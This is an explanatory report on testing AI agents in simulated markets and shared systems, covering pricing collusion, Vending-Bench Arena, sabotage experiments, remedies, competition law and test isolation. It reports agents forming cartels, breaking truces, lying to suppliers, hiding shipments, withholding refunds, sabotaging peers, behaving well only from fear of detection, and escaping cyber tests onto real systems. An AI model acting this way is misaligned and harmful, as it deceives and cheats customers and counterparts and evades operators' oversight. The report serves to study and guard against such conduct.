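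The rest of the set-up can matter as much as the prompt. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model as a seller in their market with identical products. In the first, the model received the full recent history, including rival prices, and set a single price every period. Two such sellers could keep prices high. In the second, the model received a summary of its own past profits and assigned a probability to each possible price only every 25 periods. A program then used these probabilities to draw prices at random. Two sellers of this kind moved towards the competitive price.

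The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature was responsible. Still, it shows that auditing only the model and prompt could miss the cause of high prices. The periodic set-up also needs far fewer model calls, so a firm might choose it just to save money.

Mixed set-ups can produce cycles. One seller keeps its price high, and the other learns to undercut it. The first then briefly lowers its price to win some buyers before raising it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest, and it can keep both sellers' prices above cost. A tester who saw only one cycle could mistake the brief cut for punishment, but the same cuts would appear in a run without a forced cut.

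The language models also did well against ordinary learning programs, because they adapted faster and undercut rivals that were still experimenting. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that used rival prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned. A firm may therefore have a reason to switch to a language model even if it does not want to collude, and its competitors may then do the same.

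### Closer to real markets

Some of these results hold when demand varies randomly or one firm has a better product. Fish and colleagues tested each change separately, and prices stayed above the competitive level in both tests. But the random changes were small, moving a firm's sales by less than 3% when both firms charge 1.70. A real seller may face much larger swings in sales from seasons, advertising or shortages, which can hide a rival's price cut or look like one. By Keppo and colleagues' reasoning, this should make collusion harder.

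On the other hand, real sellers have advantages that the simulated ones lacked. They can often respond to a price cut almost at once, which makes the cut less profitable. They may also buy the same software or communicate. The German petrol stations faced real customers and changing costs, and their margins still rose when both local competitors used pricing software. Those programs were not language models, however.

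The logit experiments also share one set of parameters that researchers have published many times, so a model might have learned typical prices for this market during training. Fish and colleagues reduced this risk by multiplying all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs. Keppo and colleagues checked that their model could find the right prices with unfamiliar parameters, but in that check they gave it the demand formula and had it play only one period.

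None of the logit experiments let new firms enter. In a real market, high margins may attract a competitor with lower prices, and regular customers may leave for good after paying too much. An operator can test the effect of entry by adding a low-priced seller partway through a run. If the existing sellers lower their prices and keep them low, entry has restored competition, but if they raise them again after the new seller leaves, customers are protected only while that seller is present.

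## Testing open-ended competition for deception, sabotage and gullibility

The simulated sellers in the last section could do little except set a price or an output. A real business also bargains with suppliers, answers complaints and sometimes makes deals with its rivals, over many months. Open-ended tests give AI agents the same freedom, so the agents can find strategies that no tester listed, such as inventing a competing offer or becoming a rival's supplier. Nobody can calculate the best play in these tests, so the tester has to judge an agent's conduct by reading what it wrote and checking it against what it did.

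### A simulated vending business

The best-known test of this kind is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI agents and lets them run real shops. An agent starts with $500 and one vending machine and has a simulated year to make money. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that can't pay this for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change what they agreed to sell, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

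An agent in this version has no rivals. Vending-Bench Arena adds competitors by placing several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each is still scored on its own balance.

News reports have confused the two versions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives $11,182 as Claude Opus 5's average balance after a year of competition. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as Opus 5's average in the single-agent test. In the Arena contest of July 2026, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The $11,182 therefore doesn't show how well Opus 5 competes, and none of it came from breaking agreements with rivals.

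A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so repeating it is expensive. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), one simulated year cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Most of the results below come from four to six games, so small differences between models mean little.

Long runs also make it hard to tell lies from mistakes, because models often misremember prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up. This rule probably misses some lies, but an operator can apply it to any agent whose context and reasoning are recorded.

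### Cartels and broken agreements

The Arena first attracted wide attention in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the cartel included all three rivals, but TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an arrangement with one rival over bottled water. The table lists the later contests.

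| Contest in 2026 | Result | Dealings between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7 | Both took part in price cartels |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ahead of Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 ahead of Fable 5 | Fable 5 proposed collusion, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | All three broke agreements |
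| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | No collusion |

Apart from the cartels, GPT-5.5 behaved much better than Opus 4.7 in the spring contest. Opus 4.7 invented quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid none of its customers' refund requests, while GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded everyone.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the model, before agreeing to coordinate prices, considered whether a rival might report it for collusion and decided that the rules didn't forbid coordination. It then raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against rivals who undercut the agreed price.

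Fable 5 colluded more actively, starting every cartel in its five Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Because five games is a small sample, the company also ran a separate business simulation 24 times. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12, though even this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10 in a two-sided exact test). Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, but even after adjusting for email volume, its rate of emails about coordination was more than double.

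In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". A tester who only asked the model whether price-fixing is acceptable would have got the right answer but learned little about how it behaves.

### The July contest

The agents in the July contest knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human names hid which model was which. They could report misconduct to the management, but TechRepublic notes that every report got the same automated reply and nobody intervened. The contest therefore tested how agents behave when no one enforces the rules.

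GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that no one sell drinks for less than $2.15 when all three sellers were buying them for $1.50. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Manton Reece. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting by a cent can win nearly all of them. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each earns an average of about $0.22 per customer, a third of the $0.65 margin. A seller that charges $2.14 earns up to $0.64 per customer until the others respond.

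Whether breaking such an agreement pays depends on how the others respond. If they start a price war that leaves everyone without profit for the rest of the game, breaking it pays only when the time left is less than about three times their reaction time. For example, if they react within a day, a seller should keep to the agreement until about the last three days of the year. Breaking it earlier can pay if the others react slowly or punish mildly.

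Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the games, compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut it. TechFeed also reports that Opus 5 offered to end a price war while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting on the products with the highest margins.

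The counts are hard to compare without the number of agreements each model made, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break. They also leave out other ways of putting pressure on rivals. Opus 5 set up a wholesale business without being asked and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It rejected one proposed price floor because the floor might violate the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law, but it had proposed that the sellers divide the products among themselves, which the Act also restricts.

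Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5, released two months later, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs.

### Lying to suppliers

The September models still deceived their suppliers, even without rivals. In a single-agent run, Opus 5.5 emailed a new supplier the prices it claimed its previous distributor had charged, each 78% to 80% of what it had really paid. In another run, Opus was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. That supplier matched the invented price.

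Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to remove from sale. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model in the single-agent test, never lied.

A tester who looked only for collusion would have found no misconduct in the September contest. Rivals, suppliers and customers can each suffer from different kinds of misconduct, so a tester should count each kind separately and record how many opportunities the agent had to commit it. For lies to suppliers, the number of opportunities could be the number of negotiations in which the agent cited another price.

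### Agents with incompatible tasks

Agents can also harm one another when no money is at stake. Anthropic tested this in an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model shared a computer, and each had to convert the same program to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

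All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They interfered with one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own software. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent stopped taking part |
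| Truce | All agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on at the end |

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

These shares describe only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The owner of a real system would still have had to deal with the disruption. Testers should therefore also record the most harmful action in each episode, especially since Anthropic found that more capable models can take forceful actions faster.

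A truce can also leave some users without the result they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare how well the program ran in each language and let the winner take over the code. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had assigned them. In the terms of the first section, conceding avoids the rule-breaking involved in sabotage but gives up the goal. In many of the other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a human to intervene, which at least leaves the choice to someone with authority over the program.

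All three agents ran on the same model, which may have made it easier for them to reach a truce. Copies of a model can also make the same mistake at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at once. In another experiment, agents with no way to coordinate competed for places in a job queue with limited capacity. They flooded it with requests, and in one run only 117 of 2.4 million were accepted. Each agent was only trying to get its own jobs through, so a test for hostile intent would miss this kind of harm.

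### False reports and ignored evidence

Anthropic also tested whether agents notice when someone is lying to them. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which route to take. It relied on overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, so its reports would eventually contradict the honest ones. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

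The researchers compared the models with two simple policies: trusting every report, and ignoring the lying scout as soon as contradictions with two other scouts exposed it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

A real opponent would be harder to catch than this scout, which lied at the same rate whatever the listener did. An adaptive liar could first build a good record, like the supplier in an earlier section, and then lie about the most important decision. Two scouts who told the same lie would also be harder to expose, because with two honest scouts on the other side, counting contradictions would not show which pair was lying. Testers can add both kinds of liar by changing the script.

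An agent must sometimes believe a single source against several others, so distrusting everyone isn't a solution. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent each favoured the better one. To choose correctly, each agent had to share what only it knew and take the others' facts seriously.

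Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time over 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random choice would have been right half the time, so the shared facts misled these groups and discussion did not correct the error. An operator who makes an agent more suspicious should therefore run both tests, since the change may raise its score on the first and lower it on the second.

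### Agents that get exploited

Andon Labs found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour of earlier Claude models in Opus 4.8, apart from some price-fixing. But Opus 4.8 was more gullible than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership", and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic's documentation for the model lists robustness against adversarial agents as one of its weaknesses.

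Memory loss may have been part of the problem. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at the next setting down. Its context filled up faster, so the system replaced older material with a summary more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost more information as a result. At the lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. If an agent is easy to cheat, its operator should check how much of its earlier dealings remains in its context before concluding that it is too trusting.

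People have exploited agents in real shops too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by agents in the offices of AI and related companies, where customers tried to fool the agents every day. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent gave him $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The same agent offered another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Andon Labs attributes such behaviour to training that rewards helpfulness to users, and found that reminding the agents of their profit goal helped.

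An agent can also do badly for its user without anyone cheating it. In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for the company's employees. In some versions of the market, some employees had agents based on a weaker model. They got worse deals than those with the stronger model but did not notice the difference.

They could not easily notice, because each person saw only their own deals. Someone who sells a lamp for $15 can't tell that a better agent would have got $20. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an agent negotiates well. The operator can learn more by giving two agents the same goods and instructions and comparing the prices they obtain. The market was small and the traders were colleagues, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the gap would be between strangers with more at stake.

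### Whether competition rewards misconduct

The worst conduct in the Arena came from agents under pressure to beat their rivals, which raises the question of whether competition itself produces misconduct. El and Zou (2025) tested one version of this idea in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for audiences simulated by another language model, then trained the models on the messages the audience preferred. The table shows how results and misconduct changed in the cases the paper highlights.

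| Setting | Gain for the model | Change in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

Misconduct increased even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. The increases are relative, so a large percentage increase can still mean that only a small share of messages contained misconduct. More importantly, the simulated audience had no way to check a claim or to punish a seller later for a bad product. Training on the audience's choices therefore rewarded persuasive messages, whether or not they were true.

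GPT-5.5's win over Opus 4.7 is evidence against a general rule that misconduct wins. So is the June contest, in which Fable 5 started all the cartels and came last. But these contests compare models that differ in many other ways, such as how well they buy and keep stock, so GPT-5.5 may have won despite its honesty. *Moloch's Bargain* compares the same model before and after training, which is a better way to find out what competitive pressure does to it. But it does not show how much of the gain came from the false claims, because training may have improved the messages in other ways.

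Some misconduct appears to have earned very little in the July results. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. If both models faced similar refund demands, Opus 5 saved about $108 a game by ignoring them, or 1.5% of its final balance. GPT-5.6 Sol still finished about $400 ahead of Opus 5.

Lying to suppliers can pay much better. When Opus 5.5 got a new supplier to match a price it had invented, the cost of a soda fell from $1.35 to $1.00, a saving of about 26% on every can it bought there. But skill may matter even more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, which describes the single-agent test, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. GPT-6 Astra earned $15,515 without lying, and GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428 with some lies. Both could gain far more by running the business better than GPT-6 Sol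 gained by lying.

So competition seems to reward misconduct mainly when the person making the decision can't check the agent's claims. The supplier who matched the invented price couldn't see the real one, and the audience in *Moloch's Bargain* had only the message to judge by. An operator could measure the reward by running the same model with and without a filter that blocks false claims about prices, then comparing the final balances. The difference would also show how strong the pressure to make such claims is before the operator adds safeguards, which the next section covers.

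### Whether a simulation is a fair test

Critics object that the agents often know they are in a simulation. A person who is honest in business can still bluff in a board game, because all the players have accepted bluffing as part of the game. An agent that lies to an invented supplier might be making the same distinction. Fable 5, for example, considered withholding a refund because the customers were part of the simulation.

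According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has shown that models can tell a test from real work as reliably as people can tell a video game from reality. A model that mistakes real work for a test will lie to real suppliers. This is a good reason to take the results seriously, but it doesn't show how often a model would behave this way in a real business.

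Being aware of the simulation doesn't always make a model behave worse. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it was probably against the rules, and in its reasoning it guessed at how the simulation might punish it. Andon Labs concludes that fear of consequences restrained the model, rather than ethics, unlike the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cited honesty and integrity in its reasoning. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be caught may behave worse in a real business with little oversight, so simulations can also make a model look better than it is.

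A second objection is that an agent could reasonably read its instructions as permission to use ruthless tactics. The prompt tells agents that only their final balance counts, and one version told them to do whatever it takes to maximise it. But models with similar instructions behaved very differently. GPT-5.5 paid refunds, GPT-6 Astra never lied and Opus 5.5 rejected collusion, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation. In Anthropic's conflict experiment, the agents sabotaged one another although their only task was to convert a program.

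The instructions can still make a large difference, as the pricing experiments showed. A tester can measure this by running the same games with two prompts, one that mentions only profit and one that also rules out false claims and price-fixing.

Such conditions may also explain why Anthropic and Andon Labs reached different conclusions about Opus 5. TechFeed reports that Anthropic found that it had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. Anthropic used its standard audits, while the Arena combined a profit goal, rivals and rules that nobody enforced. Both findings can be correct, but the Arena is the better guide for operators whose agents will work under similar pressure.

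Real businesses would provide more direct evidence, but the results from the vending machines of 2025 only partly resolve the objection. The agents running them did deceive real people. One based on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and invented technical details when an employee questioned it. But Andon Labs found that nearly all such deception was meant to please a customer, not to make money at someone's expense. The agents also ran on older models, and many of their customers were AI company employees trying to make them fail.

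## Limiting harmful adaptation before and during deployment

An operator can prevent some of the misconduct described in the last section by deciding, before an agent starts work, what it may change by itself. The agent should be free to adapt its tactics, but not its goal or the rules.

| Agent | May change by itself | Needs a person's approval | Off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network defender | What it monitors, which alerts it investigates first | Disconnecting a server that customers use | Its own access rights, its logs, other organisations' systems |
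| Seller | Prices within a set range | Prices outside the range, new kinds of deal | Discussing prices with rivals |
| Negotiator | The order and size of its concessions | Terms above a set value | False claims, spending over its limit |

The last column is reliable only where software enforces it. For example, a program can check each price an agent claims to be paying against the purchase records and block the message if they don't match. This would have stopped the invented soda prices in the last section, though not a vague hint about a better offer elsewhere. An operator can likewise give a network defender login details that work only on the machines it is allowed to change.

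A price range limits the harm from collusion but doesn't prevent it. In the standard market with two sellers, the competitive price is 1.473. If both operators cap their prices at 1.60 and both sellers charge that price, they still earn 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. A lower cap would reduce that share, but in a real market nobody knows the competitive price, and a cap that is too low stops the agent from passing on higher costs.

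Losses also need a limit, and a business can set one with a simpler version of the loss budget used by the cautious poker agent described earlier. If losses to one opponent pass a preset amount, the program switches to a fixed strategy and alerts a person.

### Writing the objective

Rewarding only profit encourages lies that nobody will catch, and rewarding only uptime gives a network defender a reason to leave an intruder alone when removing it would interrupt service. Rewarding only blocked attacks encourages defenders to sacrifice service, as in the trial where they made every server unreachable. A better score would combine the work that legitimate users get done, the damage from intrusions and the share of intrusions the agent reports.

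Score penalties deter misconduct only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If a lie about a competing offer saves $140 and the operator catches one lie in five, the penalty for each lie caught has to exceed $700. Limits that the system must never break should therefore be built into the software.

A model's conduct also depends on the developer's training, which the operator usually can't change. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic attributed the lies and cartels of Claude models in Vending-Bench Arena to business-specific training and to training meant to help them resist hostile agents. Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, although Andon Labs still found some price-fixing. Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat than its predecessor, so an operator who chooses a model for its honesty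 should check how easily other agents can cheat it.

Adding a second model to detect and penalise misconduct during training may not stop it. Anderson warns that if misconduct still brings high rewards, training may teach the agent to hide it rather than give it up.

### Predicting conduct from a few scenarios

An operator can try to predict a model's behaviour from a small sample before testing it at length. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Their method uses a model's choices in only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to forecast its behaviour in cases withheld from the method. Za Nzambi, one of the researchers, presented the work as a poster at a symposium at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2026.

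The forecasts had an average R² of 0.51 and a best value of 0.70, where

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A forecast with an R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and one with an R² of 1 is perfect. An R² of 0.51 leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. If a model's cooperation rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, guessing the average would typically be wrong by 30 points. A forecast with an R² of 0.51 would typically be wrong by about 21 points, and one with an R² of 0.70 by about 16.

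That is accurate enough to help choose which models to test further, but not to approve a model. Rare misconduct is especially easy to miss. If a model behaves well in all of 10 equally tempting scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of misconduct runs from 0% to 31%. A live market may also differ from the calibration scenarios in ways that change the model's behaviour.

Two other findings affect which scenarios an operator should choose. Model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational", so operators should calibrate with the prompt they plan to deploy. Models also cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. Hiding a rival's identity may therefore do little to prevent collusion if the agent can tell that the rival acts as it does.

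### Remedies for colluding sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in the standard market with two sellers, both run by DeepSeek-V3.1. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market.

The second remedy reduced each seller's profit by the expected damages for overcharging. Every period, a program estimated the chance of detection from how far prices were above the competitive level. It multiplied that chance by the seller's accumulated overcharges and subtracted the result from its profit. The sellers saw only the reduced profit, not the rule. The third remedy added another seller that charged random prices around 1.47.

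Garra used the profit-focused and aggressive prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment and ran each combination of prompt and remedy seven times. The table covers the last 50 of 300 periods. The profit score is calculated as if both sellers charged the average price.

| Remedy | Average price, profit-focused prompt | Runs above the competitive price | Profit score | Average price, aggressive prompt |
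|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 0.78 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 0.38 | 1.45 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 0.13 | 1.43 |
| Random entrant | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | – | 1.29 |

The entrant lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, and both prompts led to prices below that. Garra cautions that these low prices may reflect excessive pressure rather than a return to healthy competition. Unlike a real entrant, this one also did not need to make a profit.

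Expected damages worked without changing the number of sellers, and they grow with the harm, unlike a fixed fine. But the program needed the competitive and monopoly prices, which no regulator can look up. It also penalized sellers who were not overcharging on average. With the aggressive prompt, prices in the last 50 periods averaged 2.8% below the competitive level, yet penalties still took 1.6% of profit.

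Seven runs per remedy are too few to rank the remedies reliably. Prices were above the competitive level in 6 of 7 runs with a warning and 3 of 7 with damages, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27 in a two-sided exact test).

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in Lin and colleagues' market, where two firms can divide two products between them. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves and against one another. The researchers compared play under no rules, under a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and under published rules with automatic sanctions.

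Under the rules, a program checked the firms' output for warning signs, such as each firm concentrating on one product. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort it suspended the firm for several rounds. A firm could reduce its penalties by returning to more competitive behaviour. Each firm received a notice of its current status every round.

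| Condition (90 runs each) | Severe market division | Strong or severe market division |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Published rules with sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The sanctions reduced market division in all six pairings of models. The written ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it. Garra's warning worked better. Keppo and colleagues brought prices almost down to cost with an instruction to avoid collusion, but they doubt that regulators could rely on such prompts, because monitoring and verifying them seems impractical at present.

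Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for sanctions to deter collusion:

chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ collusive profit − competitive profit

In Lin and colleagues' main setting, each firm earns 1,800 a round by dividing the market, 356 more than by competing. A fine of 35% of that profit is 630, so it deters firms only if the chance of a fine is at least 56% in each round. If the fine takes the whole profit, a 20% chance is enough.

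The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines across 81 of the 90 runs, so the firms did not simply obey the rules. The results therefore support active enforcement more than merely announcing rules. The comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

A more serious problem is that the measure of success relied on the same signs that the program punished. A firm could avoid sanctions by making some of both products and still keep prices high by limiting its total output. Profits fell by 16%, but part of that fall was the fines. A better test would also measure what buyers pay.

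A single seller can't impose such rules on its rivals. An online marketplace could, because it sees every seller's prices and can suspend accounts.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

Operators often want agents to cooperate, for example when several of them share a computer. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested arrangements for encouraging cooperation with six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without any such arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation each arrangement achieved, and the equivalent arrangement among rival sellers.

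| Arrangement | How it works | Share of gain achieved | Equivalent among sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% | One-shot competition |
| Reputation | Partners change, but players see one another's records | 23% to 32% | A record of who has cut prices |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 59% | Tacit collusion |
| Mediator | Players can let a third party choose for them | 70% | Shared pricing software |
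| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | A cartel that fines members for price cuts |

The contracts show the conflict most clearly. When two sellers in the standard market both charge 1.70, either can gain 0.017 per potential buyer by undercutting the other. A contract requiring the undercutting seller to pay its rival 0.02 makes this unprofitable. The same kind of payment could stop an agent from taking more than its share of a computer's time, but in the sellers' case customers bear the cost of the agreement.

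Tewolde and colleagues' games have no such outsiders, so any agreement that helps the players counts as a success. They warn that cooperation can become collusion and recommend using their results with caution.

Competition between models may strengthen the effect. In a simulated population where the more successful models spread, repetition, mediation and contracts all achieved at least 99% of the possible gain. This would be desirable among agents that share a computer, but among sellers it would mean that market pressure favours the models best at sustaining a cartel. The simulation used only six models and three repetitions of each match-up, so it's weak evidence about real markets.

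An operator can reduce the conflict by limiting who the agent may make deals with. The operator could allow contracts with suppliers, customers and the company's other agents, but prohibit any deal with a rival about prices, output or customers. It should also withhold tools that make these prohibited deals easy, such as a private message channel to competing sellers.

### What competition law covers

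In the United States, Section 1 of the federal Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing*, a comparison of three state laws, explains that parallel prices alone don't prove a violation. A plaintiff also needs evidence of an agreement, or facts that point to coordination instead of independent decisions. Prosecution is therefore hard when two agents keep prices high only by reacting to each other. If the agents email each other to agree on a minimum price, as agents did in Vending-Bench Arena, a court could treat the emails as evidence of an agreement.

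State laws have gone further, mainly by targeting software that several competitors share.

| Jurisdiction | Rule on competitors' prices | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Bill to presume an agreement when firms share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm | In a Senate committee in January 2026 |
| California | Bans the use of shared pricing algorithms in a conspiracy, and coercing others to adopt their recommendations | In force since January 2026 |
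| New York | Bans software that coordinates rents between landlords | Enacted, but facing a court challenge in January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bans some software for setting rents, but allows the use of public data | Enacted |

Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted As Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* covers the federal bill and the New York challenge. RealPage, which sells software to landlords, argues that New York's ban violates its right to free speech. The state agreed not to enforce the ban against RealPage or its customers until a court rules on the company's request for an injunction.

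California's law is the broadest because it covers every industry. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* explains that a "common pricing algorithm" is any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The law makes no exception for public data. It also lets a lawsuit proceed when a conspiracy is plausible, even if the plaintiff has not ruled out independent action.

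The definition could cover two rivals that buy the same pricing agent. But the ban requires a conspiracy or coercion, so it probably doesn't cover tacit collusion between independently chosen agents. Brumfield notes in *California trains its sights on algorithmic collusion* that some people think the amendment mostly restates existing law.

California's amended antitrust law carries large penalties. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* gives maximum criminal fines of more than $6 million for businesses and $1 million for individuals, plus civil fines of up to $1 million. Baker McKenzie's *US Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026) lists $250,000 for individuals, which was the limit before the amendments.

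Other laws concern prices based on customers' personal data, and are relevant to agents that adapt to individual buyers. A September 2026 survey in National Law Review, *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, covers such rules in Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey and New York. New York already requires sellers to disclose the practice, and Connecticut will generally ban it for retailers from July 2027. New York City's council has also approved a ban, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

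European law has a similar gap. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms, and the UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar ban. A concerted practice can be looser than an agreement, but EU courts have long allowed firms to adapt intelligently to their rivals' conduct as long as they have no contact that replaces competition with cooperation. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and impose remedies without finding that any firm broke the law, which makes it easier to act against tacit collusion.

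An AI agent is not a legal person, so liability for its conduct falls on the firms and people behind it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is considered to control the pricing algorithm it uses and can't escape liability by blaming the algorithm. California's law covers distributors as well as users, so the vendor may also be liable. According to a column in the Indian newspaper Mint, existing legal doctrine can already apply to autonomous agents and may extend too far.

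Regulators could also require agents to pass a certification test before they make market decisions. The pricing experiments suggest that such a test would need several kinds of rival, forced price cuts and measurements of what customers pay. But a certificate would apply only to the combination of model, prompt and memory that the tester examined. Even then, the result could change with the mix of sellers in the market, as it did in Lee's experiment. Certification would therefore work better with continued monitoring than as a one-time approval.

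### Isolating the tests

Anderson describes how AI agents undergoing cyber evaluations in 2026 acted on real systems outside their tests. A prompt that tells an agent to stay inside the test is therefore not enough. The test network should have no connection to the internet or the company's own systems, and its passwords should work nowhere else. If the agent needs an outside service, the tester can supply a simulated copy. Before the agent starts, the tester should confirm that the isolation works by running a harmless program that tries to contact an outside address.

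Runs also need to be isolated from one another. If they share storage or accounts, an agent can leave messages for the next run, and the runs are no longer independent repeats. The tester should erase shared storage after each run, watch the agents live and be able to stop them at once. Anderson recommends monitoring with a different model, ideally from another family, because copies of the same model may fail in the same way.

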